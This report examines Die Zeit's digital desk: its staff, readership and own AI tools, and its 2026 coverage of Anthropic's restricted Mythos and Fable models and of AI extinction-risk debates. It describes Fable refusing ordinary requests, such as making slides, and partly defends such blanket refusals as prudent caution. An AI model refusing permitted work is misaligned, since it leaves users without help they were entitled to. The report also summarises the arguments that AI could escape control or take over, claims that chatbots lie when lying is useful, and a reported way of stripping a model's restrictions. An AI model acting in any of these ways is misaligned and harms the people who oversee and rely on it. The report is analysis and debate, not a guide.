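# The digital desk of Die Zeit and its coverage of AI

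## What is Die Zeit's digital desk, who writes for it, and whom does it reach?

Die Zeit is a national weekly newspaper from Hamburg. Its first issue came out on 21 February 1946, and it appears on Thursdays. Its long articles are well known in Germany, and its politics are usually placed between centrist and left-liberal. The Digital section of its website, zeit.de, covers technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, "the digital desk" means the editors and regular authors of that section.

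The paper and the website have long had separate newsrooms. Zeit Online GmbH, a wholly owned subsidiary of the publishing house, runs the site with its own editorial office, which at one count had around 70 editors, graphic designers and technicians. The online newsroom has been based in Berlin since 2009. Giovanni di Lorenzo has edited the paper since 2004, and Jochen Wegner took over the site in March 2013. For most of this time both the site and its newsroom were called ZEIT ONLINE. By June 2026 the pages of zeit.de carried the paper's name, DIE ZEIT, though they still tagged the account @zeitonline for sharing on social media. Profiles of the journalists and trade articles about them mostly use the older name for the same newsroom.

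Two companies from the Holtzbrinck publishing family each own half of Die Zeit. Holtzbrinck (2026) announced on 3 June that Dieter von Holtzbrinck Medien would transfer its 50 percent to the other owner, Verlagsgruppe Georg von Holtzbrinck, on 1 January 2027, if the antitrust authorities approve. The owners promised that the transfer would not change the organisation and said that Die Zeit would keep working with the Handelsblatt and Tagesspiegel groups, which belong to Dieter von Holtzbrinck's company. The Berlin daily Tagesspiegel, the business paper Handelsblatt and the IT news site Golem.de have shared online content with zeit.de over the years, so a technology article there may have come from outside Die Zeit's newsroom.

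### Telling the desk's work from the rest of the site

The quickest way to tell whether an article belongs to Die Zeit's Digital section is to check its web address for /digital/. The section has its own entry in the main menu, alongside politics, business and science, but articles about AI appear all over the site. Annika Benzing's *Anthropic veröffentlicht einen Teil von umstrittenem KI-Modell* (2026), for example, covers the American AI company Anthropic and its model Mythos. A reader might expect to find it under Digital, but it appears in the company news part of the business section. The article is signed, and Benzing has her own author page. It is good evidence of what she reported and of what Die Zeit thought worth publishing, but much weaker evidence about the digital desk.

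Items under /news/ need more care. Two examples are Die Zeit's *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor* (2026), whose headline is about a proposal by Anthropic, a rival of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, to pause the AI race, and *Thüringer Digitalminister würde KI-Verwendung kennzeichnen* (2026), on a minister in the state of Thuringia who would label the use of AI. Neither has an author in its page data. Both have a stock sentence with the topic and headline inserted ("here you will find information on the topic ...") instead of a proper summary like the two-sentence one for Benzing's article. Their page data also exclude them from the index of Outbrain, a service that recommends articles to readers, while Benzing's article is open to it.

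All of this is consistent with the site publishing news agency text with little or no editing, but it doesn't prove it. The keywords of the Thuringian item include Deutsche Presse-Agentur (dpa), the German news agency, but also the minister, the state premier and the city of Erfurt. They seem to list whoever and whatever the story mentions, and dpa may be there only because the minister gave it an interview. An agency credit normally appears at the end of the text, so that is the place to check. With or without that credit, an unsigned item under /news/ is not evidence of what the desk thinks. For example, a headline about Anthropic calling for a pause may only reflect an agency's choice of news that morning.

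Since March 2017, Die Zeit has kept part of its online content behind a paywall, at first under the label Z+. Paywalled pages still show a teaser (the headline and a short description), and their page data still include the author, the date and whether access is free.

A reader can learn from the headline and description of Benzing's article that Anthropic had released a restricted version of Mythos and that German authorities were warning of cyberattacks carried out with its help. The headline and description don't show which authorities gave the warning, what evidence it was based on, or whether Benzing found it convincing. The article is free to read, but if it had been behind the paywall, a non-subscriber could have cited it only for those two points. Headlines are also a weak guide to an author's opinion, because editors at most newspapers help write them and want people to click.

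### The authors

Jakob von Lindern's career is the easiest to trace of anyone's on the desk. According to Worldcrunch's *Jakob Von Lindern*, an author page on a site that publishes foreign journalism in English, he studied economics and political science in Cologne and Istanbul while training at the Cologne School of Journalism. He later spent five years in the school's management, responsible for digital training. As a freelance he wrote for Handelsblatt, the technology magazine t3n and Die Zeit, mostly about how the internet is changing the world. He joined ZEIT ONLINE in March 2021, ran his department as acting head from January to November 2023 and then became its deputy head. The profile doesn't name the department, but his subjects suggest it is Digital. Somebody else must have taken over as head in late 2023.

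Two of his articles from 2025 show the range. In March, Worldcrunch published a translation of a piece von Lindern wrote with Meike Laaff on Europe's search for an alternative to Starlink, the American satellite internet service on which Ukraine relies. In November, it published a translation of his piece on a Hamburg start-up that brings AI to the skilled trades. Going by the headlines, neither is about AI as a danger in itself. Two articles are a tiny sample, though, and an editor at Worldcrunch picked them for readers abroad.

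Eva Wolfangel's work on AI includes an interview in 2023 and a test of Anthropic's model Fable. Stella Schalamon also writes about AI for the site.

Some of the newsroom's technology expertise has sat outside the digital desk. In the 2010s ZEIT ONLINE set up a senior team for investigations and data journalism, described in *Why Zeit Online created team to lead investigative and data stories* on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. One of its four leaders was Kai Biermann, the newsroom's specialist in digital matters and data protection. The others were Karsten Polke-Majewski, until then deputy editor, the business editor Philip Faigle and the head of data journalism, Sascha Venohr. Venohr described the team as a hub that would lead big stories and decide how other desks picked up parts of them. A long investigation of a technology company could easily involve several departments under this arrangement,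 so its byline would show who worked on it better than the section it appeared in.

### The readers

There are no published audience figures for the desk itself. The available figures cover the newspaper, its subscriptions or the website as a whole, and most of those readers will skip most articles about AI.

IVW, which audits the circulation of German newspapers, counted 504,404 subscriptions to Die Zeit in the second quarter of 2025, according to Holtzbrinck's *DIE ZEIT records the highest subscription circulation in its history*. That was 28,731, or 6 percent, more than a year earlier. About 56 percent of the subscriptions (281,186) were digital. Subscriptions and single copies together came to 550,501, and total sales, which also include copies sold in other ways, came to 633,352.

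The digital figure is high for a weekly. The Reuters Institute's *Germany* (2026), a country report from a journalism research centre at Oxford, lists 253,000 digital subscriptions for the tabloid Bild, 139,000 for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and 105,000 for the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The comparison is rough because these papers are dailies and their figures are more recent than Die Zeit's, but a few months' difference can't explain the gap between Die Zeit and the two broadsheets. Holtzbrinck's June announcement gave only a round number for 2026, "more than 500,000 subscribers". This suggests that the gains of 2025 have held, but it is too imprecise to show any further growth.

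Readership differs from circulation because several people can read one copy. The survey ma 2025 Press Media II, part of a long-running German study of media use, found 1.3 million readers of the weekly, 52,000 more than the year before, according to Holtzbrinck's *DIE ZEIT defends its leading position and continues to expand its reach*. No other weekly newspaper in the survey grew. Around 2012, when circulation was about 504,000, an estimate put the readership slightly above 2 million. If the two estimates are comparable, each copy now has fewer readers than it did then. That would make sense for a paper that has moved towards digital subscriptions, which family members are less likely to share than a printed copy.

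A count for January 2019 put the website's visits at 75.1 million, with an average of 2.34 pages per visit. One loyal reader may account for dozens of visits in a month, so the count doesn't show how many people read the site. It is also too old to be a good guide to the audience for articles on AI in 2026.

More recent evidence comes from the German part of the Reuters Institute's yearly news survey, conducted in January 2026 (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing*). In *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*, Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026) showed 2,001 adult internet users a list of about 60 news brands and asked which they had used in the past week. Online, tagesschau.de, the site of the public broadcaster ARD, came first with 20 percent, followed by the portal t-online with 17 percent. The news channel n-tv and Bild.de had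 14 percent each. Die Zeit is not among these four, so its weekly online reach was at most 14 percent.

These percentages are based on what people remember of their week, and the Reuters Institute stresses that they do not measure web traffic. A brand's online and offline figures cannot be added together, because the same person may appear in both. The institute also treats year-on-year changes of two percentage points or less as statistically insignificant, so most yearly changes for a site with modest reach cannot be read as real gains or losses.

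The survey's trust scores require even more caution. Respondents rate 15 widely used brands from 0 to 10, and the Reuters Institute counts any rating of 6 or more as trust. Each brand's score excludes respondents who have never heard of it. In 2026 the ARD's Tagesschau led, ahead of regional and local newspapers and ZDF heute, the news programme of the other national public broadcaster. Hölig and colleagues point out that many brands have similar scores and warn against using them to name the most or least trustworthy news source in the country. Respondents also rate each newspaper as a whole, and are probably not thinking of its reporting on AI when they do.

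The paywall is probably the biggest limit on the desk's reach. Hölig and colleagues found that only 11 percent of German internet users had paid for online news, or used a paid service, in the previous year. The share was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 22 percent, up from 15 percent in 2025. It was lowest among those aged 55 and over, at 7 percent. Of those who paid, 42 percent wanted content they could not get elsewhere. A desk with specialist authors can offer such content, but people who don't pay see only the teaser.

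### The publisher's own stake in AI

Die Zeit also builds products with the technology that the desk reports on. *Sebastian Horn*, a speaker page for SXSW London 2025, lists Horn as both director of AI and deputy editor-in-chief at ZEIT ONLINE. The newsroom had recently launched Ask Zeit Online, which answers readers' questions using generative AI and other AI methods. In June 2026 the site's menu promoted a test version of a new search with a slogan that translates as "stop searching, find answers". This search may be a successor to Ask Zeit Online or a separate project. Benzing's article also came with an audio version, and the word "speechbert" in the file's address is weak evidence that the voice is synthetic.

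Die Zeit's answering tools compete, on a small scale, with the chatbots of the companies it covers. So far, few people in Germany use chatbots for news. Hölig and colleagues found that 5 percent of German internet users had done so in the past week, and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each reached 2 percent. Among the 99 chatbot users in the sample, the most common request, at 48 percent, was a question about a news topic, which is what a newspaper's own answering tool is for. Nineteen percent rarely or never clicked through to the original sources. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has reason to offer answers itself, because it loses income when a reader gets the answer from ChatGPT and never opens the article.

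Readers may not trust it. Only 13 percent of respondents said they could usually trust news in a chatbot's answers, compared with 58 percent for the news they themselves use. The survey did not ask about tools that a newspaper runs on its own articles, which people may well trust more. But Horn holds both posts, so one of the newsroom's senior editors is also responsible for AI at the company and has a professional interest in how well the technology works and how readers respond to it.

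## How does the desk report on AI companies and the laws meant to govern them?

Over five days in June 2026, zeit.de covered Anthropic's release of a restricted version of its model Mythos and the US government's intervention that followed. The searches made for this report found no signed article on OpenAI as a company, on the EU's AI Act or on the Digital Omnibus that amended it, but they were too limited to show that Die Zeit published none. This section therefore relies mostly on the Anthropic articles, in which the only legal measure is American.

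### The release of 9 June

Anthropic at first let only government agencies and selected companies use Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model built on the same technology with some abilities blocked. The full version, Mythos 5, remained available only to the agencies and partner companies. That evening, zeit.de published two short news texts about the release, time-stamped 13 minutes apart.

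Die Zeit's *Anthropic macht Top-KI-Modell mit Einschränkungen verfügbar* (2026) is an agency item. According to a notice above the text, the site imported it automatically from dpa, and Die Zeit's editors did not work on it.

dpa cited only Anthropic. It attributed two claims to the company, that Fable programs better than earlier models and that Anthropic had tested the guardrails extensively. But it reported as fact that an earlier version of Mythos had found flaws in widely used software, some of them unnoticed for decades. It also mentioned a fear of devastating cyberattacks, without saying whose it was.

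The dpa text does not include the claim that Mythos was too powerful to release. Instead, dpa reports that agencies and companies got early access under a programme called Glasswing so they could secure their own systems. This more modest idea is a reason to give defenders access first, and it is compatible with a general release later.

Benzing's article in the business section carries her byline, but its source line also credits the news agency AFP. Readers can't tell which sentences she wrote, so the article is weaker evidence of her own reporting than the byline suggests.

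Benzing's article, unlike the dpa item, includes sources from outside the company. It cites Anthropic for the restrictions, but also reports warnings from officials of Germany's domestic intelligence service and politicians who specialise in security. Before the release, they had warned that criminals or foreign states could use Mythos for cyberattacks. The teaser called them all "German authorities", which is not quite right for the politicians.

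Her opening describes the danger through these warnings and doesn't examine Anthropic's own claim. It calls the model "umstritten" (controversial), a word that lets news writers avoid specifying who disagrees with whom about what. The original headline also used the word, describing the release as "part of" a controversial model. When the site later listed the article beside another agency item, Die Zeit's *Anthropic sperrt Top-KI-Modell nach Regierungs-Anordnung* (2026), the headline referred to a "variant" of Mythos and no longer included "controversial". The new wording is more accurate because Fable is a separate version with some abilities blocked.

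### Wolfangel's test of Fable

A day later, the desk published its own article, *Ist Anthropics neues KI-Modell Fable gefährlich?* ("Is Anthropic's new AI model Fable dangerous?"), for which Wolfangel (2026) tried out the model. The article is paywalled, but non-subscribers can read the teaser, a picture caption, the first two paragraphs and a summary that the site generated with AI.

Wolfangel opened with three requests that Fable would not fulfil: making slides on how to program with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool; doing quick journalistic research on a well-known person; and answering a question about the work of an IT security researcher. Her verdict is roughly "pretty picky". The caption, which an editor may have written, is harsher, describing Fable as censored for safety and so heavily filtered and throttled that its abilities are hard to judge.

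The examples are well chosen. According to dpa, the restrictions covered cybersecurity and biotechnology, among other things. The question about the security researcher is at least close to cybersecurity, but research on a public figure is hard to connect with either subject. Readers of the dpa report would have expected the model to refuse requests on those two subjects, but Wolfangel found that it also turned down ordinary office work.

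The slides that never got made are evidence that the filter blocks harmless requests. They don't answer her headline's question of whether Fable is dangerous, because a filter can also fail by letting dangerous requests through. To test for that, specialists would need more than a day to try to get forbidden help out of Fable.

Of the three accounts of the release, Wolfangel's is the most openly sceptical about the claim that Mythos was too powerful. The teaser puts the claim in the verb form German uses for reported speech, as any news writer would, but her text also uses the word "angeblich" (supposedly), which suggests doubt. Mythos was "supposedly" too dangerous to publish, and in the teaser Fable is a "supposedly" safe version of it. These two doubts are in tension, because if Mythos was never so dangerous, it matters less whether the filters on Fable work.

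A good reply to the first doubt is that finding flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades is a concrete achievement, which dpa reported without hedging. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems before anyone had repaired them. That risk is also a defence of the refusals. When a company first releases a model like this, blocking too much wastes some of users' time and annoys them, but the company can loosen the filters later, whereas it can't undo a cyberattack. This doesn't excuse every refusal, and the one about the slides looks like a plain mistake, but it explains why a cautious company might accept a lot of them.

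According to the AI-made summary, which gives some idea of what subscribers could read, critics suspected that the strict safety measures might be aimed at Anthropic's competitors. It also says that experts warned about the risks and costs of using Fable, particularly because of its opaque workings, and that doubts remained about its usefulness despite impressive performance. The summary doesn't name the critics or experts. The site warns that these summaries can contain errors, and the one for Benzing's article attributes the German warnings to politicians alone, omitting the intelligence officials.

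A company that is about to sell shares has an obvious interest in being known for unusually powerful technology. Die Zeit's dpa item ended by reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, but didn't connect this to the talk of danger. The Digital section also covered the business side. One of its headlines that month, about Anthropic, was "They have the vibe on their side", and the article's web address contains the German word for a stock market listing and the name of OpenAI. Another headline, on a newsletter about the listing of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, described Apple as stumbling along behind while Anthropic charged ahead. Headlines like these show that the section treated Anthropic as a contender in a race.

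### The American order

On the morning of 13 June, four days after the release, Anthropic blocked everyone's access to its new models. Schalamon (2026) covered this in *Anthropic sperrt Zugang zu neuen KI-Modellen*, a free article in the Digital section that credits dpa alongside her. So the desk bases some of its news on agency material, as the business section did with Benzing's article.

The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on grounds of national security. Schalamon explained that the order also covered people in the United States without US citizenship, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone, at least for the time being. The order alone would have shut out most of Die Zeit's readers, but the wider block is relevant to judging what the government and Anthropic each did. The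 article's AI-generated summary omits this distinction and describes Anthropic as blocking the models on the government's orders.

Die Zeit's dpa item, published less than three hours before the time stamp on Schalamon's article, gives Anthropic's explanation for the order, which is that the government believed it had learned of a way to remove the software's restrictions. This is weak evidence because it is a company's account of what officials believed, and the company was in dispute with those officials. Schalamon also relied on Anthropic's statement for the news of the order, and linked to it so that readers could check the wording. Her teaser drops the attribution and presents the order as fact.

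If the government's reported concern was justified, Fable's filters were too weak, whereas Wolfangel had found them too strict. Both can be true, because a filter may block a journalist's innocent, plainly worded question and still fail against someone who has worked out how to get around it. A reader who saw only one of the articles would get a one-sided view of the model.

Schalamon's opening sets out the order and the company's response without taking a position on whether governments should have such powers. The photo caption is more pointed. It mentions that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had said only days earlier that the government should stop potentially dangerous AI software if necessary. Readers may well take this as a hint of hypocrisy because, according to the AI-made summary, Anthropic now considered the block excessive and complained that the government had given it incomplete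 information.

The hint is a little unfair. Someone can want the government to have an emergency brake and still object when it pulls the brake without explaining why. The government's best argument is that an emergency power is of little use if officials must first prove their case to the company, and that they may have good reason not to disclose a method others could copy. But this is a stronger argument for blocking the models for everyone than for an order based on citizenship. An American criminal could use the same method, and the foreign employees the order shut out may have included some of the people best placed to fix the problem.

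The summary also mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the use of the company's AI for autonomous weapons and surveillance. This gives readers reason to ask whether security was the only motive for the order, though the dispute alone can't answer that question.

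## What do its authors say about AI catastrophe, effective altruism and longtermism?

When Amodei asked for a government that could stop dangerous AI, he was taking part in a dispute much older than Fable. Some researchers and company heads warn that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Critics answer that these warnings distract from harm AI already does, or that they benefit the companies. The clearest evidence of one desk author's views is an interview Wolfangel gave to a podcast, not to Die Zeit, in 2023.

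### The warning and the objections

Two short texts made the warning widely known in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the signatories, but the laboratories went on training larger models. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, signed that statement.

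According to the argument for extinction risk, an AI could kill everyone without being malicious. Suppose a company builds a system that plans better than any person and gives it a slightly wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable enough system would tend to secure these things whatever its goal. Researchers can't yet check reliably what goal a trained system has learned. They may also get only one try, because a system that has taken control won't let them correct the mistake. Even a 1 percent chance of this killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

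Critics reply that surveillance, fraud and discrimination by automated decisions are hurting identifiable people now, and that lawmakers know roughly what to do about them. Attention is limited, so parliamentary time spent on a machine nobody has built can't be spent helping those people. Critics also point out that many of the loudest warnings come from people selling the product. Calling a technology powerful enough to end the world advertises it, and a rich company can afford strict licensing more easily than a newcomer can.

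The point about motives is a good reason to ask people with nothing to sell, but it doesn't prove that the warnings are false. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The point about attention is strongest where the two concerns compete for the same money or time, but often they don't. For example, a law that lets outsiders test a model before release could help against both discrimination and loss of control.

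### Wolfangel's interview of 2023

That autumn, Wolfangel set out her view in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a podcast episode from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, started from scenes in the satirical novel *QualityLand*.

Wolfangel sees AI as ultimately statistics, since systems look for patterns in large amounts of data and use them to predict an output. Weak AI solves one task, such as finding a route from A to B. Strong AI would be more general, and she thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might be on the way there because they could do things their developers hadn't expected. One of her examples was the trick question of how many animals Moses took onto the ark. Earlier models often got it wrong when they answered quickly, as people do, but the newest ones immediately identified Noah as the correct name.

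She was much less impressed by superintelligence, which she described mainly as the machine that wipes us out in dystopias. In bpb's shorter version of the episode, she called this not totally realistic and asked where such a system would get its own motivation, since nobody had found any trace of one. She also objected that people often don't distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, although a system with wider uses doesn't automatically lead to our downfall.

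She worried more about misuse. A researcher had recently shown her that chatbots could lie to people when lying was useful. She thought they lied only because a human had given them a task, but criminals and spies could exploit the ability.

Her question about motivation is fair, but it addresses a weaker argument than the one made by people who warn of catastrophe. A system can do harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, without any wish of its own. Wolfangel herself gave a good example, in which researchers removed ethnic origin from a system's data to stop it from discriminating, but the system inferred it from things like names and places of residence. She stressed that systems get round rules by finding patterns, not out of malice. But if a system can get round a rule without wanting to, its lack of a motive doesn't protect anyone, and more capable systems will get round more rules.

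Still, inferring someone's ethnicity is far from ending humanity, which would take long-term planning and the power to act in the world. The chatbots of 2023 lacked both. Wolfangel said a language model couldn't achieve much as long as it was stuck in the computer, but access to tools, starting with the internet, would change the question completely. By 2026 such access was ordinary. Claude Code, the tool she wanted Fable to make slides about, writes programs and can run them on the user's computer.

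Her test of Fable doesn't show whether she has changed her mind about extinction, because it concerned the danger of hacking, a form of misuse. It does continue a complaint from 2023, when she described a trade-off between good behaviour and full performance. Google's chatbot Bard, which had looser filters, had told her that it loved her and wanted to marry her, while OpenAI's stricter chatbot was better behaved but duller. Her doubts about the danger of Mythos fit the interview less well, since a model that finds security flaws for criminals is a clear case of the misuse she had called realistic.

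In 2023 she argued for regulation. She thought that rules built into the systems would keep failing, so society should decide what to use AI for and what to keep it away from. She didn't accept that Europe was too small to matter. During a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she had heard large American companies describe how they adapted their products to European data protection law, sometimes for the whole world because a single version was simpler. Such regulation is a good answer to discrimination or surveillance, which depend on how someone uses a system, but a weaker one to loss of control, because the danger could arise while an American or Chinese company is still testing a model, before any European uses it.

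### A demand or a proposal?

In early June 2026, a few days before the release of Fable, Anthropic published a blog post on slowing down AI development. Zeit.de published two articles about it on the morning of 5 June. The headline of Simon Sales Prado's article, *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), described Anthropic as demanding a pause, while the headline of a dpa agency report, which Die Zeit published unedited, described the company as proposing one. Both articles quote the post in German translation, and the closer their wording is to Anthropic's own, the weaker the verbs are.

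| | Sales Prado, with AFP, 5:18 a.m. | dpa item on the site of Die Zeit, 8:43 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "fordert" (demands) | "schlägt vor" (proposes) |
| First sentence | "hat sich ausgesprochen" (has come out in favour) | "bringt ins Gespräch" (floats the idea) |
| Anthropic, as quoted | a slowdown would be "desirable" | it would be good "to have the option" of slowing down or pausing |

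In the passage dpa quoted, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause, which is different from wanting a pause now, so even "proposes" is a little strong. "Demands" is stronger still, although German headline writers use "fordert" for almost any political wish, and the article's first paragraph used the milder wording. Sales Prado's second paragraph also began with the condition that companies in different countries would have to take part.

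An AI-made summary at one of the article's two web addresses contains a worse mistake. In the passage Sales Prado quoted, a slowdown would let society and safety research keep pace with the technology. According to the summary, AI development should pause to keep pace with society, which wrongly implies that the technology is lagging behind.

The choice of verb affects how suspicious a reader will be, because a company that demands a pause shortly before selling shares looks as if it wants to freeze the race while it is doing well. dpa's fuller account makes this reading less likely. Anthropic conceded that the large developers would have to agree, and its research institute planned to work with others on a system for checking that nobody was secretly carrying on. This is a sensible place to start, because without such checks each company has to fear that its rivals will cheat.

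But critics can also draw on the same account. Anthropic refused to pause on its own because it said this would only change who was in front. A company that will stop only when everyone else does has given up nothing so far, and dpa saw no willingness in the industry to agree on a pause. Amodei had said in Davos in January that the race with China made slowing down very hard because an enforceable agreement was hardly possible. dpa also recalled that Musk had supported a six-month pause years earlier while, as later emerged, he was setting up his own AI company.

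Anthropic defends its position by arguing that if one careful company dropped out, the most advanced models would be left to less careful ones. That is plausible, but only if Anthropic really is more careful and its staying in the race doesn't speed up the others. Neither news article examined these conditions.

Six days later, Die Zeit's *Anthropic-Chef* (2026), an unsigned news item, shifted the emphasis from agreements between companies to the state, with a headline that the government should be able to stop risky AI. Such a power would solve the problem of enforcement inside the United States, but not the problem with China that Amodei had raised in Davos.

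Sales Prado's article appeared in the politics section and credits AFP, so it is better evidence of how Die Zeit handled the news than of what the digital desk thinks. One of the article's two web addresses had 478 reader comments.

### The calls of September 2026

In September Amodei went further and called outright for slower development. Articles on this call by the desk's authors would best show where they stand, but searches found none on zeit.de. All the zeit.de results came from June, which may be a limit of the news index. Other German outlets covered the call in different ways, judging mostly from headlines and teasers.

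On 12 September, Euronews' *Anthropic-Chef Amodei fordert KI-Bremse wegen Superintelligenz-Risiken* (2026) linked the call with superintelligence in its headline. ntv's *Anthropic-Chef fordert langsameres Tempo bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026) added that Musk and Altman agreed, and its teaser presented a recent incident as a possible wake-up call for the industry. Both headlines used "fordert", and the verb was more accurate here than in Sales Prado's June headline.

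Two days later, an article in the left-wing Berlin daily taz, *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* (Lagozinski, 2026), focused on the companies' motives. Its headline referred to a slowdown with ulterior motives, and according to the teaser, experts suspected that altruism had little to do with it. On the same day, the Science Media Center, which supplies German journalists with statements from researchers, published nine responses to Amodei's call. According to the teaser of *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) favoured regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

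The two pieces are compatible, since a company can profit from a true warning. But the taz teaser only gives reasons to distrust Amodei, without addressing whether he was right. The Science Media Center also includes a section on the researchers' conflicts of interest, so readers can consider the experts' motives too.

In *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, written for ntv, Stoppel (2026) used a thought experiment to explain how a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The line above the headline, "Fate as a paperclip", points to one by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence with the harmless goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. This directly answers Wolfangel's question of 2023, because the machine has no motive beyond the task that people gave it. A thought experiment can show that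 such a catastrophe doesn't require malice, but not how likely one is, so the teaser's claim that some insiders see a real risk within a few years needs separate evidence.

The taz returned to the subject on 3 October and flatly rejected the extinction claim. The headline of Sander (2026), *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, agreed that AI will kill us all, but in a different way than readers think. The teaser called the extinction claim ridiculous and the real threat much more immediate, and a longer version of the headline described the claim as a diversion by Anthropic. A more immediate threat doesn't make a distant one ridiculous, though it may well deserve more attention, and the nine researchers' summary suggests that the distant threat isn't ridiculous.

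Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI* contrasted fears of a total loss of control with the view that such fears are science fiction, and announced its own assessment. The picture published with it is dated 18 September.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the early money and thinking behind warnings of AI catastrophe came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A single news search found no zeit.de article on either. One search is far too little evidence to conclude that Die Zeit has ignored them, and it doesn't show what the desk's authors think.

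In 2023, the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org published *An odd and peculiar ideology*, a detailed attack on longtermism. In it, Menhard interviewed the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had once written for the Future of Life Institute and now considered longtermism dangerous. Menhard's introduction described AI as "supposedly" threatening humanity, and Wolfangel later used the same word to express doubt about Mythos.

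Torres traced effective altruism to a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance makes no difference to our duty to help. The movement's first organisation, Giving What We Can, dates from 2009 and focused on global poverty. In the early 2010s, some members changed their priorities after reading a 2003 paper by Bostrom on how many people could live in the future.

The reason is the number of people who could live in the future. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted ten million years, more than 4,000 times the 117 billion who have lived so far. Bostrom's figure for a universe full of simulated people is 10^58. An action that helped 0.0001 percent of them would reach 10^52 people. Even if it had only one chance in 10^40 of working, the expected number of people helped would be a trillion, compared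 with the 1.3 billion who live in poverty today. On this arithmetic, almost any effort for the far future outweighs almost any effort for the present.

Torres saw two dangers in this. It makes any disaster that humanity survives look trivial, even a climate catastrophe that kills tens of millions of people, mostly in the Global South. It could also lead believers to accept violence, because almost any number of deaths is small compared with such a future. Torres also objected to the utilitarian theory behind the calculations, which in Torres's view treats people as containers for happiness and so makes it a duty to create more happy people.

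Writers from the movement have answers to most of this criticism. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the total risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is one in six, and that the risk of one caused by AI is one in ten. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the case for working on AI safety doesn't depend on chances as small as one in 10^40. William MacAskill, another co-founder, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations which justify doing harm for a greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when they are. MacAskill also counted clean energy among the good causes for longtermists.

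Ord's reply answers the charge that longtermism rests on absurdly small probabilities, provided one trusts the estimates, which are personal judgements. MacAskill's reply to the fear of violence is less complete. He tells sensible readers what not to do, but Torres was worried about the rare believer who accepts the arithmetic and ignores that advice.

The objection about containers may be right, but it wouldn't refute the warnings about AI. A person can want to prevent the deaths of the eight billion people alive now without feeling any duty to create future people or having heard of Bostrom's 10^58.
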